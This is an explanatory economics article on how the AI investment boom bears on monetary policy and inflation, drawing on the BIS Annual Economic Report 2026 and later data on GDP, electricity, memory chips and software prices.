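# AI as a monetary policy and inflation problem in the BIS Annual Economic Report 2026

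## What the BIS said about AI in June 2026

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, argued that the boom in spending on artificial intelligence (AI) had become a matter for monetary policy, the use of interest rates to control inflation. If the boom continues at its current pace, it could push prices up, because AI firms need a great deal of electricity, construction work and specialised equipment, some of which is already scarce. It could also stop suddenly and reduce economic growth. AI's long-run effects on productivity, jobs and incomes are still very uncertain, and the BIS advised central banks to adopt strategies that would hold up in any of these cases. The argument appears in *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of the BIS's Annual Economic Report, published on 28 June.

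The BIS was founded in 1930 and is based in Basel, Switzerland. Sixty-three central banks and monetary authorities own it, including the US Federal Reserve Board, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the People's Bank of China. The members' countries together produce about 95% of world GDP. The BIS gives its members a forum for discussion, economic research and banking services. It sets no interest rates, and central banks are free to ignore its advice, although journalists like to call it the central bank of central banks. The report matters mainly because the people who set interest rates read it. The BIS (2026) introduced the report with a note that the views in it are not necessarily those of the member banks.

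### How a central bank uses its interest rate

Most central banks try to keep inflation near a target, often 2% a year. Their main tool is the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that they set and that other borrowing costs tend to follow.

Suppose a bakery can borrow $200,000 at 6% to open a second shop, and expects the shop to earn $13,000 a year before interest. Interest would be $12,000 a year, so the bakery plans to go ahead. Now suppose inflation is 3% and the central bank raises its policy rate by one percentage point. The bakery's lender passes the rise on, which brings the interest to $14,000, and the bakery drops the plan. A builder loses a job and an oven maker loses an order, so both have less scope to raise prices. When enough firms and households make the same calculation, inflation slows. A cut in the policy rate has the opposite effect.

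Aggregate demand is total spending in an economy, and aggregate supply is the total output it can produce. Potential output is the output the economy can sustain without inflation rising or falling. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. If an economy could sustainably produce $500 billion a year and is producing $510 billion, the gap is plus 2%. Firms are paying overtime and struggling to hire, and they tend to raise prices. At $490 billion the gap is minus 2%, and inflation tends to fall. Nobody can measure potential output directly, so central banks have to estimate it.

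AI complicates estimates of both aggregate demand and potential output. A data centre adds to demand as soon as construction starts, but it adds to potential output only later, and only if people use it to produce more than they otherwise would.

### Tariffs, then oil

In 2025 the US government raised tariffs steeply and forecasters cut their growth forecasts, but most of the expected damage did not occur. The BIS gives several reasons for this, and AI is only one of them. Exemptions and trade deals brought the average US tariff down to about 10% in practice, from an announced peak of more than 25%. Chinese exporters sold more to the rest of Asia. The US companies most exposed to tariffs absorbed about two thirds of the extra cost through lower profits and passed the rest on to customers.

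AI spending also did much to support growth. The BIS cites some estimates that it added roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025, and Asian suppliers of chips and other equipment benefited from the orders. Optimism about AI also drove up share prices, which led households that owned shares to spend more (a wealth effect). Interest rates helped too. Most central banks had been cutting them, and by late 2025 many had paused close to neutral, the level that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back.

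The United States and Israel struck Tehran on 28 February 2026, as AFP recounted in eNCA's *BIS warns 'pressure points' putting global economy at risk* (2026). By early March, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, had stopped. According to the BIS, the closure cut crude oil supply by more than 10 million barrels a day, or 13% of normal world supply, compared with around 8% in the energy crises of the 1970s. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose by 67% in less than two weeks, briefly reaching $120 a barrel. Prices of plastics and fertilisers rose by about half. Investors who had expected central banks to hold or cut rates began to expect increases in economies including the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada.

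The energy shock reached the AI supply chain through helium. Chipmakers use the gas for cooling and cleaning, and many Asian economies buy most of theirs from Qatar. Some big Asian technology companies said they had enough in stock to avoid immediate trouble, but they grew more worried as the conflict went on.

By the time the BIS published its report, the worst seemed to be over. Its General Manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, told reporters that the ceasefire and the reopening of the strait were "good news", but he expected the oil market to take some time to return to normal (Jones, 2026, *BIS says debt, AI boom and fragilities raise global risks*, Reuters).

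### When to leave the policy rate alone

An oil shock is difficult for a central bank because it raises prices and lowers output at the same time. Raising the policy rate to contain prices lowers output further. Central banks usually look through the shock, which means they leave the policy rate unchanged when a temporary supply problem raises prices.

The reasoning is partly arithmetic. If higher fuel prices raise the general price level by 1% in March and prices then carry on as before, annual inflation is one percentage point higher for twelve months. It then falls back without a rate increase, because from the following March the year-earlier prices already include the increase in fuel prices. A higher policy rate would not have produced more oil, and it would have put some people out of work.

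Looking through a rise in the oil price only works if it doesn't set off further rises. Lorry drivers may ask for higher wages to cover their fuel. Their employer then raises its delivery charges, the supermarket raises its prices, and the supermarket's staff ask for more pay. Economists call these reactions by firms and workers second-round effects. They can keep inflation going long after the oil price has come down, and a central bank that is still looking through at that stage has waited too long.

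The BIS still finds the case for looking through temporary shocks compelling, "but only up to a point". Its economists used a model to compare a central bank that holds its rate fixed during an oil shock with one that follows a Taylor rule, a standard formula that raises the policy rate as inflation and output rise. As the simulated shock became more severe, holding the rate fixed added more to inflation and prevented a smaller share of the lost output. The trade-off was even worse when firms based their prices partly on past inflation. That assumption is hard to dismiss so soon after the post-pandemic inflation surge, and the BIS warns that even a short shock could now set off second-round effects. It allows more patience when the shock severely hurts growth and people still trust the central bank to bring inflation back to target.

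The BIS gives this advice only for energy, and it would fit AI poorly. Looking through is meant for price rises caused by lost supply. In the BIS's account, the near-term danger from AI comes from added demand, which the policy rate acts on.

### The four pressure points

The BIS picks out four "pressure points" where the world economy could run into trouble: persistent inflation, the sustainability of AI investment, financial vulnerabilities and public debt.

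The report's discussion of inflation covers oil, gas, fertiliser and plastics but does not mention AI. The BIS fears that the rise in inflation will last, because oil markets need time to rebalance and higher input costs take months to reach shop prices. Large energy shocks also seem to raise inflation by more than their size alone would suggest, possibly because firms can absorb a small cost increase but not a big one. However, some countries use less than half as much energy per unit of output as two decades ago, and labour markets have cooled since 2022, which makes a wage-price spiral less likely.

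The BIS published two different figures on the same day for how much global inflation has risen since the conflict began. The chapter gives half a percentage point, but in *Strengthening foundations for the future* (2026), Hernández de Cos told the BIS's annual general meeting that the rise was one percentage point. Both figures use the same kind of weighted average of national inflation rates. The gap is plausibly due to timing, because the speech uses June forecasts of oil stocks and the chapter uses May ones, but the BIS does not explain it in either document. It is safest to treat the rise as between half a point and one point.

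The second pressure point is AI investment. The BIS accepts that AI could raise productivity a good deal, but it has doubts about the spending. The five largest hyperscalers, the cloud companies that do most of the building, are on course to spend more than a trillion dollars over 2025 and 2026, which exceeds their spare cash. The BIS thinks competition may be pushing them to over-invest. It also sees a physical limit in shortages of electricity, advanced chips and power grid equipment. The chapter's most direct statement about AI and current prices is that demand for computing power is already putting pressure on electricity prices and input costs, which could spill over into inflation.

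Financial vulnerabilities are dangerous mostly because they would make other problems worse. Share prices are high, AI companies have taken on more debt, and some of their financing arrangements are opaque to outsiders. The BIS describes two ways the AI boom could end. Investors could lose faith in AI, or an energy shock could raise inflation and lead central banks to raise interest rates, which would bring down share prices.

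Public debt limits what governments and central banks can do about any of this. In advanced economies, budget deficits, excluding interest payments and adjusted for the business cycle, averaged 1.9% of GDP from 2022 onwards, up from 1.1% over the previous two decades. Higher policy rates add to a government's interest bill, so a heavily indebted government has reason to press its central bank to keep rates low. The BIS wants central banks to put price stability first even when that makes finance ministries' work harder.

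Andrea Maechler, the BIS's Deputy General Manager, told AFP that each of the four was probably manageable alone, eNCA reported. She worried that they would amplify one another.

### The advice on AI

The BIS gives its monetary policy advice on AI in one paragraph, the third of five in the chapter's section on the subject. It first says that AI capital expenditure, or capex (spending on data centres, chips, servers and the power and network equipment that AI needs), has helped global growth. It adds that if this spending keeps growing fast over the next few years, demand pressures could intensify, especially where power, construction and specialised inputs run short.

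The BIS also describes the opposite danger, that the companies behind the build-out pull back. These companies are few, they pay for part of the build-out with debt, and their cash flows depend on one another. A pullback could hurt global growth, particularly if existing financial weaknesses amplify the fall. In the longer term, the BIS regards AI's effects on productivity, labour markets and income distribution as highly uncertain, along with the role of monetary policy itself. It concludes with a recommendation: "Monetary policy strategies should be robust across a wide range of scenarios."

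A "robust" strategy gives up some performance in the most likely future to avoid a bad mistake if a different future occurs. For example, a central bank might keep its policy rate low because it expects AI to raise productivity soon. That works if the productivity gains arrive on time, but if they arrive five years late, the low rate will have fed inflation in the meantime. A robust strategy would have guarded against that. However, the BIS does not explain how to weigh one scenario against another, so two central banks could both claim to be following its advice while moving their rates in opposite directions.

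Energy is the main inflation concern in the report, and the two paragraphs before the one on AI deal with the oil shock and how to respond to it. AI is a secondary and largely conditional source of price pressure. The BIS's press release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), warned that the surge in AI spending might prove unsustainable but did not mention that it might raise prices.

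The BIS also did not recommend a path for interest rates, whether because of AI or for any other reason. Hernández de Cos told reporters that it would be "unwise" for now to prescribe how central banks should react to AI, according to Jones. He instead emphasized that they should be ready to act if people lost confidence that inflation would return to target.

The BIS sees a resemblance between the AI boom and earlier booms that ended in recession, and infers that there are "potential downside risks in the near term". Some of the press coverage was more dramatic. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) concentrated on the BIS's comparison with canals, railways and the internet. In Fortune, the headline on Lichtenberg's *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (2026) described the AI boom as "headed for a reckoning".

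### What the BIS added between June and September

In his speech of 28 June, Hernández de Cos went a little further than the chapter's policy section by connecting AI to inflation through the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps output at potential and inflation stable. He said that if AI raises the natural rate and central banks do not keep up, inflation will probably rise, and if AI lowers it, the opposite will happen.

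Two staff papers followed in July. Both carry a notice that the views are their authors' and may not be those of the BIS, so neither is an official addition to the June advice. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper of 14 July, quantifies the feared over-investment with a model in which competing firms spend around 50% more than would be efficient.

*AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), the paper of 28 July, is closer to what a rate-setter would want to know. The researchers set out a sequence that the June policy paragraph had left implicit, in which AI may push inflation up first and pull it down later, once productivity gains have spread. They thought the first stage might have begun, though only modestly. They were more concerned that AI moves demand and supply at the same time. Strong growth could mean that the economy's capacity has increased,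 or only that companies are building a lot of data centres, and a central bank that confuses the two will set its rate too low or too high. They suggested that the central bank move gradually and base its decisions on the data, which is more specific than anything in the June chapter's paragraph on AI.

Hernández de Cos (2026) returned to the subject in a speech in Mumbai on 10 September, *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*. He said that the aims of monetary policy had not changed but that AI was making the economy harder to interpret. Potential output and the natural rate were difficult to estimate before the boom, and he thought the errors could now grow, which would leave central banks less sure of the output gap. He cited the 28 July paper several times but did not repeat its suggestion of gradual moves. He thought central banks would need more "policy agility",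 among other qualities.

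## How much the AI boom adds to total spending

A central bank sets one policy rate for a whole economy, so it can usually ignore a boom in a single industry. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the BIS thinks AI spending has become too large to ignore. Its evidence includes a trillion dollars of capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and estimates that AI may have added a percentage point to US growth in 2025, though the report does not name them. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that spending on data centres and IT factories had reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States and more than 1% in Australia.

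All three figures are plausible, but they measure different things. The demand that AI adds inside the US economy is much smaller than the trillion-dollar figure.

### Company accounts and national accounts

The trillion-dollar figure comes from what the companies tell their shareholders. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, found that the same five firms' capital expenditure was $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. The 2025 and 2026 amounts add up to about $1.14 trillion, which fits the BIS figure.

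Company accounts cover spending worldwide. If a US cloud company builds a $1 billion data centre in Sydney, the full amount appears in the company's capex, but Australia's national accounts record the investment. This may help explain why Australia has a higher share than the United States, where the hyperscalers have their headquarters.

The company totals also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The five firms already spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom began. But the totals leave out smaller builders. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four specialist data-centre companies spent another $38 billion in 2025. The years also don't quite match, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

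Aldasoro and colleagues measured spending within each country instead. Their figure of 0.8% for the United States covers data centres, the equipment inside them and factories that make IT products, whoever pays for them.

| Figure | What it covers | Where the spending takes place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 trillion over 2025 and 2026 | Capex of five companies | Worldwide | BIS |
| 1.2% of US GDP in 2025 | Capex of the same five companies, divided by US GDP | Worldwide | Wachter and Wachter |
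| 0.8% of US GDP | Data centres, their equipment and IT factories | United States | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| More than 1% of Australian GDP | Data centres, their equipment and IT factories | Australia | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| About one percentage point of US growth in 2025 | AI-related investment | United States | BIS |

Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies' capex to reach 2.4% of US GDP in 2026. They compare this with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when spending peaked at about 1.5%, but acknowledge that dividing worldwide spending by US GDP gives only an approximate ratio.

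The last row of the table is a contribution to growth, so it depends on how much AI spending rose during the year. A company that spends $100 billion every year adds nothing to growth after the first year. The five companies' capex rose by $155 billion in 2025, which would be only about half a percent of US GDP even if they had spent all of it in the United States. An estimate of a full percentage point therefore probably includes much more than hyperscaler capex, perhaps software and the computers that other firms buy. Estimates of AI's contribution can differ a lot just because they include different kinds of spending.

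### Subtracting imports

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because the other categories include goods made abroad.

Suppose a data centre costs $100, and $60 of that goes on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $60, so GDP rises at first by $40, the value of what local builders, electricians and suppliers produced.

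Imported AI equipment leaves GDP roughly unchanged, because it is subtracted as an import and added as investment or inventories. In November, Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reported an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter. The Russian newspaper concluded that AI investment was holding the economy back, but that conclusion leaves out the matching addition to GDP.

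Euler's figure is still useful because it shows roughly how much the usual investment figures overstate AI's effect on US production. Semiconductors, computers, components and telecoms equipment made up 28% of US imports in the quarter. Some of these goods were bought early because a 15% tariff on polysilicon products was due to take effect on 4 December.

In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth in the third quarter as imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors subtracted, implying a net contribution close to zero. That is probably too low, because Chinn's investment figure leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where most of the local work is. Using the first official estimate a month earlier, James Hamilton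 wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was making a big contribution, but a "more modest" one after imports.

Wachter and Wachter cite a lower estimate for 2025 than the one the BIS quotes. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics found that AI accounted for about one fifth of the 2.2% rise in US GDP over the year to the fourth quarter, or a little over 0.4 percentage points. That is less than half the BIS figure. Subtracting imports could explain most of the gap. If 60% of the spending went on imports, as in the example above, one percentage point would shrink to 0.4. However, I chose that share only to illustrate the arithmetic, and the two estimates also cover different periods.

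The $40 is only the first effect, because builders spend part of their wages and some of that spending becomes income for other local people. If each recipient spends a quarter of the extra income on domestic goods and services, the $40 eventually grows to about $53. Economists call this a multiplier. Chinn suspects that the multiplier is small for most AI equipment, but probably not for the construction of data centres and power stations.

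Some data centre construction may also displace other construction. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, noted that US investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other kinds of equipment had barely risen in two years. Baker attributes part of this to AI, citing reports that firms could not find construction workers, although deportations have also reduced the supply. If a data centre takes electricians who would otherwise have wired a hospital, GDP rises by less than $40.

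To judge whether output is above potential, a national central bank should therefore start with spending net of imports, because a server assembled in Taiwan uses no American workers or factories. It then needs to add follow-on spending and subtract any spending that AI has displaced. Gross spending is still useful for judging pressure on the world price of chips, but it is a poor guide to the US output gap.

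### Exports from Asia

The $60 that the United States spends on imports adds to production in other countries, so the data centre adds the full $100 to world production. The BIS's members include central banks on both sides of this trade, which is a good reason for it to quote gross figures as well.

Much of the money goes to Asia. US imports of AI-related products, from chemicals to finished equipment, rose sharply in 2025. Purchases from China fell, but the BIS found that higher purchases from other Asian economies largely offset this, and Asia's share of these imports stayed around 60%. The exports supported growth across the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

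But export earnings overstate the effect on production. Aldasoro and colleagues found that goods with high AI content had the fastest export growth, and that a large part of the increase came from higher prices. If a Korean chipmaker sells the same number of chips for twice the price, its export earnings double but Korea's real GDP does not change. Export volumes also rose, and only that part of the increase counts towards real growth.

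Economists have raised their growth forecasts partly because of spending on AI. Aldasoro and colleagues compared forecasts for 2026 made in October 2025 and June 2026, and found that investment was an important driver of the upward revisions in several countries. AI probably explains much of that investment, but the comparison does not separate AI investment from other kinds. Forecasts had also recovered during 2025, partly because tariffs were lower than announced. The BIS estimates that the lower tariffs cut the expected loss of global output by about a third.

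### Share prices and household spending

AI can also raise spending through the wealth effect. People who have nothing to do with data centres may save less, take a more expensive holiday or retire sooner when their shares go up.

AI firms' share of the total value of the US stock market rose from 24% in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. If the market had been worth $100 at the start and the $76 of non-AI stocks had not changed in value, AI stocks would have had to more than double, from $24 to about $51, to reach 40%. The whole market would then have risen by about 27%. US households are also more exposed to such gains now. The BIS reports that the value of their stocks relative to their income has more than doubled since 2010.

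The size of the wealth effect depends on how much of each extra dollar of wealth people spend, and neither the BIS nor Aldasoro and colleagues give a figure. Suppose households own shares worth twice their annual disposable income, and share prices rise by 10%. Their gain equals 20% of a year's income. If they spend 3 cents a year out of each extra dollar, their spending rises by 0.6% of income. At 1 cent it rises by 0.2%, and at 5 cents by 1%. At these illustrative rates, the wealth effect could plausibly be as large as AI's direct contribution to US growth after imports. As with capex, spending stops growing once share prices stop rising, but it stays at the higher level.

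Baker notes that total US wages had risen only 0.6% over the previous year after inflation, while consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter. Baker infers that people were running down their savings and that richer households were probably spending some of their stock market gains. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on spending that wages cannot explain, not on a direct measure of the effect. In October, consumer spending stalled after inflation and the saving rate rose from 3.6% to 4.1% (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Axios), but one month of data is too little to confirm or refute Baker's view.

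### Do countries that are ready for AI invest more?

Aldasoro and colleagues also looked for AI's effect by comparing 14 advanced economies. They divided the countries into those above and below the median score on an International Monetary Fund index of how prepared each country was for AI in 2023. The index covers digital infrastructure, workforce skills, regulation and capacity for innovation. Business investment since the end of 2023 had grown faster in the better-prepared group.

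They also asked whether this came at the expense of housing or public investment. In a larger sample of 32 economies, eight of them emerging markets, total investment was also higher where preparedness was high. They took this as a sign that AI had not simply displaced other projects. Baker's figures suggest otherwise for the US, and an average across countries can easily hide such an exception.

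The comparison shows a correlation that could have arisen without AI. Countries that are well prepared for AI tend to be rich, with skilled workers and good infrastructure, and companies might have invested more there anyway. The index measures readiness to use AI rather than spending on it. With only 14 countries, a boom in one or two of them could also account for much of the difference between the groups.

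Comparing industries within each country is somewhat more convincing, because it removes influences that affect a whole country equally. In September, Hernández de Cos cited BIS research that made this comparison across 56 economies and 16 industries. Output in industries more exposed to AI grew faster in countries better prepared for it. However, faster output growth could come from higher productivity as well as higher demand.

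### Growth and capex in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the revised estimate the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published on 25 November. Its first estimate was 3.4%. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. The actual increase over the three months was about 1.1%.

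AI spending was plainly part of this growth. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. But quarterly economic growth varies for many reasons, and it was only 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the AI boom was already well under way.

The upward revision is also weaker evidence of strong demand than it looks. Software accounted for much of the increase in estimated investment, mainly because of new data on producer prices, as IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) explained. The BEA estimates real investment by adjusting the dollars spent for changes in prices. If software prices rose by less than it thought, its estimate of real investment goes up even if companies spent no more. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate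 Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of real growth by 0.9 percentage points but the estimate of growth in current dollars by only 0.6, so roughly a third of the revision reflected lower estimates of price increases.

In the same release, consumer spending and private fixed investment combined grew 5.8%. Many economists watch this measure because it leaves out trade, inventories and government spending, which can be erratic. But during an AI boom, it overstates the pressure on US producers because it counts imported servers in full.

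Growth seems to have slowed since. In *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, Chinn (2026) reported late-November estimates of 2.9% fourth-quarter growth in both GDP and the narrower measure of private spending.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with at least $640 billion in their January plans. These totals leave out Oracle, so they are not directly comparable with the BIS's figures for its group of five.

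By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, which leaves about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter. That would be close to the third-quarter level, so their capex might add little to growth in that quarter even if it stayed near a record. The calculation is rough because Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes leased equipment, while Amazon's forecast covers only cash spending.

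Forecasts for 2030 are harder to interpret. Hernández de Cos and the July paper both say that the industry expects global AI investment to grow from about $500 billion today to $3–4 trillion by 2030, which sounds like an annual amount. The June chapter attributes a projection of $3–4 trillion to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, but plots it as the total for 2025 to 2030. Wachter and Wachter's estimates for the five hyperscalers already add up to $2.2 trillion by the end of 2027, so if $3–4 trillion were the six-year total, AI spending would have to fall sharply after 2027.

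The companies have promised to spend more in 2027 but haven't given totals. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the group of five. The latter would be another record, but spending would rise by $335 billion, less than the $374 billion increase expected in 2026. AI capex could therefore make up a larger share of the economy in 2027 but add less to its growth than in 2026.

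## How the boom pushes prices up

The AI boom can raise prices by adding to total spending or by causing shortages of particular inputs. An electrician who earns more from data centre work spends more on restaurant meals and holidays. If the economy is already producing as much as it can sustain, that extra spending raises prices generally. Data centres also need transformers and memory chips, and when these are scarce, their prices rise even if many workers elsewhere are unemployed.

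A central bank can do much more about spending than about shortages. Raising the policy rate doesn't increase the supply of scarce equipment such as electrical transformers, and may even delay the construction of factories to make it.

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about shortages, because they are easier to see. Statistical agencies publish the prices of chips and electricity every month, but they cannot tell how much AI adds to the price of a restaurant meal.

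### When one price rise becomes inflation

Suppose a household spends $100 a week, including $5 on electricity, and the price of electricity doubles. If its income and electricity use stay the same, it has $90 left for everything else instead of $95. Restaurants and clothes shops lose business and eventually cut their prices or raise them more slowly. Electricity has become more expensive relative to other things, but the average price level may change little.

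In practice, firms are usually quicker to raise prices than to cut them, so the average price rises for a while. The direct effect on inflation is the item's share of consumer spending multiplied by its price rise. In this example, a 5% share and a 100% price rise add five percentage points. As with oil, the effect drops out of annual inflation after twelve months unless the price rises again.

A shortage turns into general inflation if wages and other prices start to rise too. This can happen through second-round effects, or because the central bank keeps its rate so low that people can pay for the electricity without giving up anything else. A series of unrelated shortages is more dangerous than a single one, because people may stop expecting inflation to come down. *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes J.P. Morgan economist Abiel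 Reinhart, who thought the Federal Reserve could live with one or two temporary shocks but would worry more about a sustained series. AI's effect on prices followed those of tariffs and the Iran war.

The effect of extra spending is harder to estimate, but it can be roughly calculated. Pantheon's estimate implies that AI added a little over 0.4% to US output in 2025, after subtracting imports. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each extra percentage point on the output gap raises inflation by 0.2 points, this would add about 0.08 points to inflation. A wealth effect of the same size would double that. The true effect could be larger in an economy that is already short of workers.

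Aldasoro and colleagues point out that standard economic models tend to predict that AI will raise inflation, because households start spending some of the extra income they expect from it before they receive it. Households that expect AI to take their jobs would spend less.

### Electricity and the grid

US electricity production was flat for more than a decade, then rose by 2.5% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. In March 2026 it was 3% higher than a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman*, reports these figures from David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management, who attributes much of the growth to data centres.

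Even demand growth of 3% a year can have a large effect on the wholesale price of electricity. In many US power markets, every power station receives the price of the most expensive one in use. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts, which its cheaper stations can just supply at $40 per megawatt-hour, and the next station costs $60 to run. If a data centre then needs another 5 megawatts, the wholesale price rises from $40 to $60 for everyone.

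Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover the cost of the wires. But data centres can push up that part too, if the utility has to build new lines and substations and spreads the cost over all its customers. Where the grid has spare capacity, a data centre can lower that part of the bill by taking on a share of the costs other customers were already paying.

Grid equipment has also become more expensive. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that US producer prices for switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, were rising at double-digit annual rates, close to those during the pandemic shortages. Prices for engineering work on power and municipal utility projects rose 7.3% in the year to May 2026, the most since the series began in 2009.

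Consumers were already paying more for electricity. Prices rose 5.9% in the year to May, according to Rugaber, compared with annual increases of about 2% in early 2025. They rose 0.9% in October, the largest monthly increase in half a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026).

A 10% rise in electricity prices directly adds about 0.25 percentage points to US consumer price index (CPI) inflation if electricity makes up about four fifths of the combined weight of electricity and piped gas. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) gives household energy a weight of 3.283% in the CPI. Subtracting fuel oil (0.084%) and propane, kerosene and firewood (0.083%) leaves 3.116% for electricity and piped gas, and four fifths of that is roughly 2.5%. Even if the whole 3.116% were electricity, the effect would be only 0.31 points.

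By the same calculation, the 5.9% rise in electricity prices in the year to May accounted for about 0.15 percentage points of the 4.2% inflation rate. If electricity prices would have risen by 2% anyway, the rise beyond that accounted for about 0.1 points.

AI is not responsible for all of that 0.1. Natural gas is the largest source of US electricity, and household gas prices rose by 10.8% in 2025, compared with 6.7% for electricity, according to FreightWaves' *Consumer Price Index reports continued hikes in 2025*. Manuel Abecasis and Hongcen Wei of Goldman Sachs forecast in February that electricity inflation would slow from 6% to 3% in 2028 because gas would become cheaper, as Fortune (2026) reported. Their forecast suggests that data centres are not the only thing pushing prices up. Even without data centres, utilities would have to pay to replace old lines and repair storm damage. A household's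 bill doesn't show how much of an increase comes from each of these causes.

Electricity prices also affect other prices. A restaurant that pays more to run its ovens and freezers may charge more for meals. Abecasis and Wei expected such costs to raise core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and therefore household electricity bills. This effect takes longer to appear, and it is harder to trace because a restaurant's prices also depend on rent, wages and ingredients.

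### Memory chips and computers

Data centres and laptops need similar memory chips, and manufacturers cannot expand production quickly. When cloud companies place large orders, laptop makers have to pay more for the remaining chips. Memory now makes up 35% to 40% of cloud companies' capital spending on AI, two to three times its historical share, according to a Bank of America estimate in the Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI*.

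The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to 'insane' levels in US* (2026) reported in June that memory chips that sold for $100 six months earlier cost $300. O'Trakoun found that US producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26% in the year to April, the largest increase in more than four decades of data.

Memory is only one part of a computer, so computer prices rise by much less than memory prices. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains $100 of memory and the price of memory triples. The maker's costs rise by $200. If the maker absorbs half of that increase, the laptop's price rises by 10%. Kelly thought in May that companies had passed on only some of their higher costs. Goldman's equity analysts expected the average price of computers and non-Apple smartphones to rise by about 10% in 2026.

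In June, Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15% to 25% and blamed AI data centres' demand for memory and storage. Microsoft announced on the same day that the Xbox would cost $100 more by August. Apple has an incentive to blame a shortage rather than its own profit margins, but Sony, Dell and HP also raised prices, which makes a common cause more likely.

These increases had reached the official consumer statistics by the autumn. EconoTimes reported that US prices for computers and peripherals rose at an annual rate of 25% over the three months to October (about 5.7% over the period), and that smartphone prices had a record increase. Stifel analyst Thomas Carroll had already said in May that prices of technology goods were rising faster than wages for the first time in 65 years.

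Tariffs explain little of the rise in chip prices. AI-related imports faced an effective US tariff of only 4.5%, compared with 12.1% for other goods, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis research reported in *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026). Exemptions covered about 69% of these imports. A 4.5% tariff could not triple the price of memory even if buyers paid all of it. Tariffs may matter more for switchgear and other power equipment, because the main exemption is for consumer electronics.

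The Iran war also cut supplies of helium for chipmaking, but memory prices had started to climb several months before the war.

### Software and the price indexes

Software companies have added AI features to their products and raised subscription prices. Lichtenberg cites Microsoft, which raised the monthly price of its personal Microsoft 365 plan by 30% in January 2025, and Intuit, which raised the price of its accounting program QuickBooks by 45% that August. AI features raise the companies' costs because they pay for computing power each time a customer uses one, but some companies may be using AI as an excuse for a price rise they wanted anyway.

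How much this matters for inflation depends on the index. The United States has two main consumer price indexes, the CPI and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, and the Federal Reserve uses the PCE index for its 2% target. Software and accessories make up 1.2% of core PCE but only 0.035% of core CPI, according to *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis bases the PCE weights on what businesses sell to consumers, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics bases the CPI weights on surveys of what households buy.

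Between November 2025 and March 2026, the price index for this category rose by about 20%, or 73% at an annual rate. It had fallen by an average of about 5% a year over the previous 25 years. Barbarino and colleagues calculate that the jump added two thirds of a percentage point to core PCE inflation, which ran at an annual rate of 4.4% over those four months. The same jump would add less than 0.03 points to core CPI inflation.

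They suspect that much of the jump is a measurement error. The BEA takes its software price index from a CPI category that also includes USB flash drives and blank discs, although the PCE category contains no flash drives. The researchers checked online shops and found that the 20 best-selling flash drives had become about 70% more expensive since November, largely because data centres use the same kind of memory. The official figures therefore counted part of the rise in flash drive prices as a rise in software prices. Correcting this would reduce the PCE category's contribution to core goods inflation by up to a quarter.

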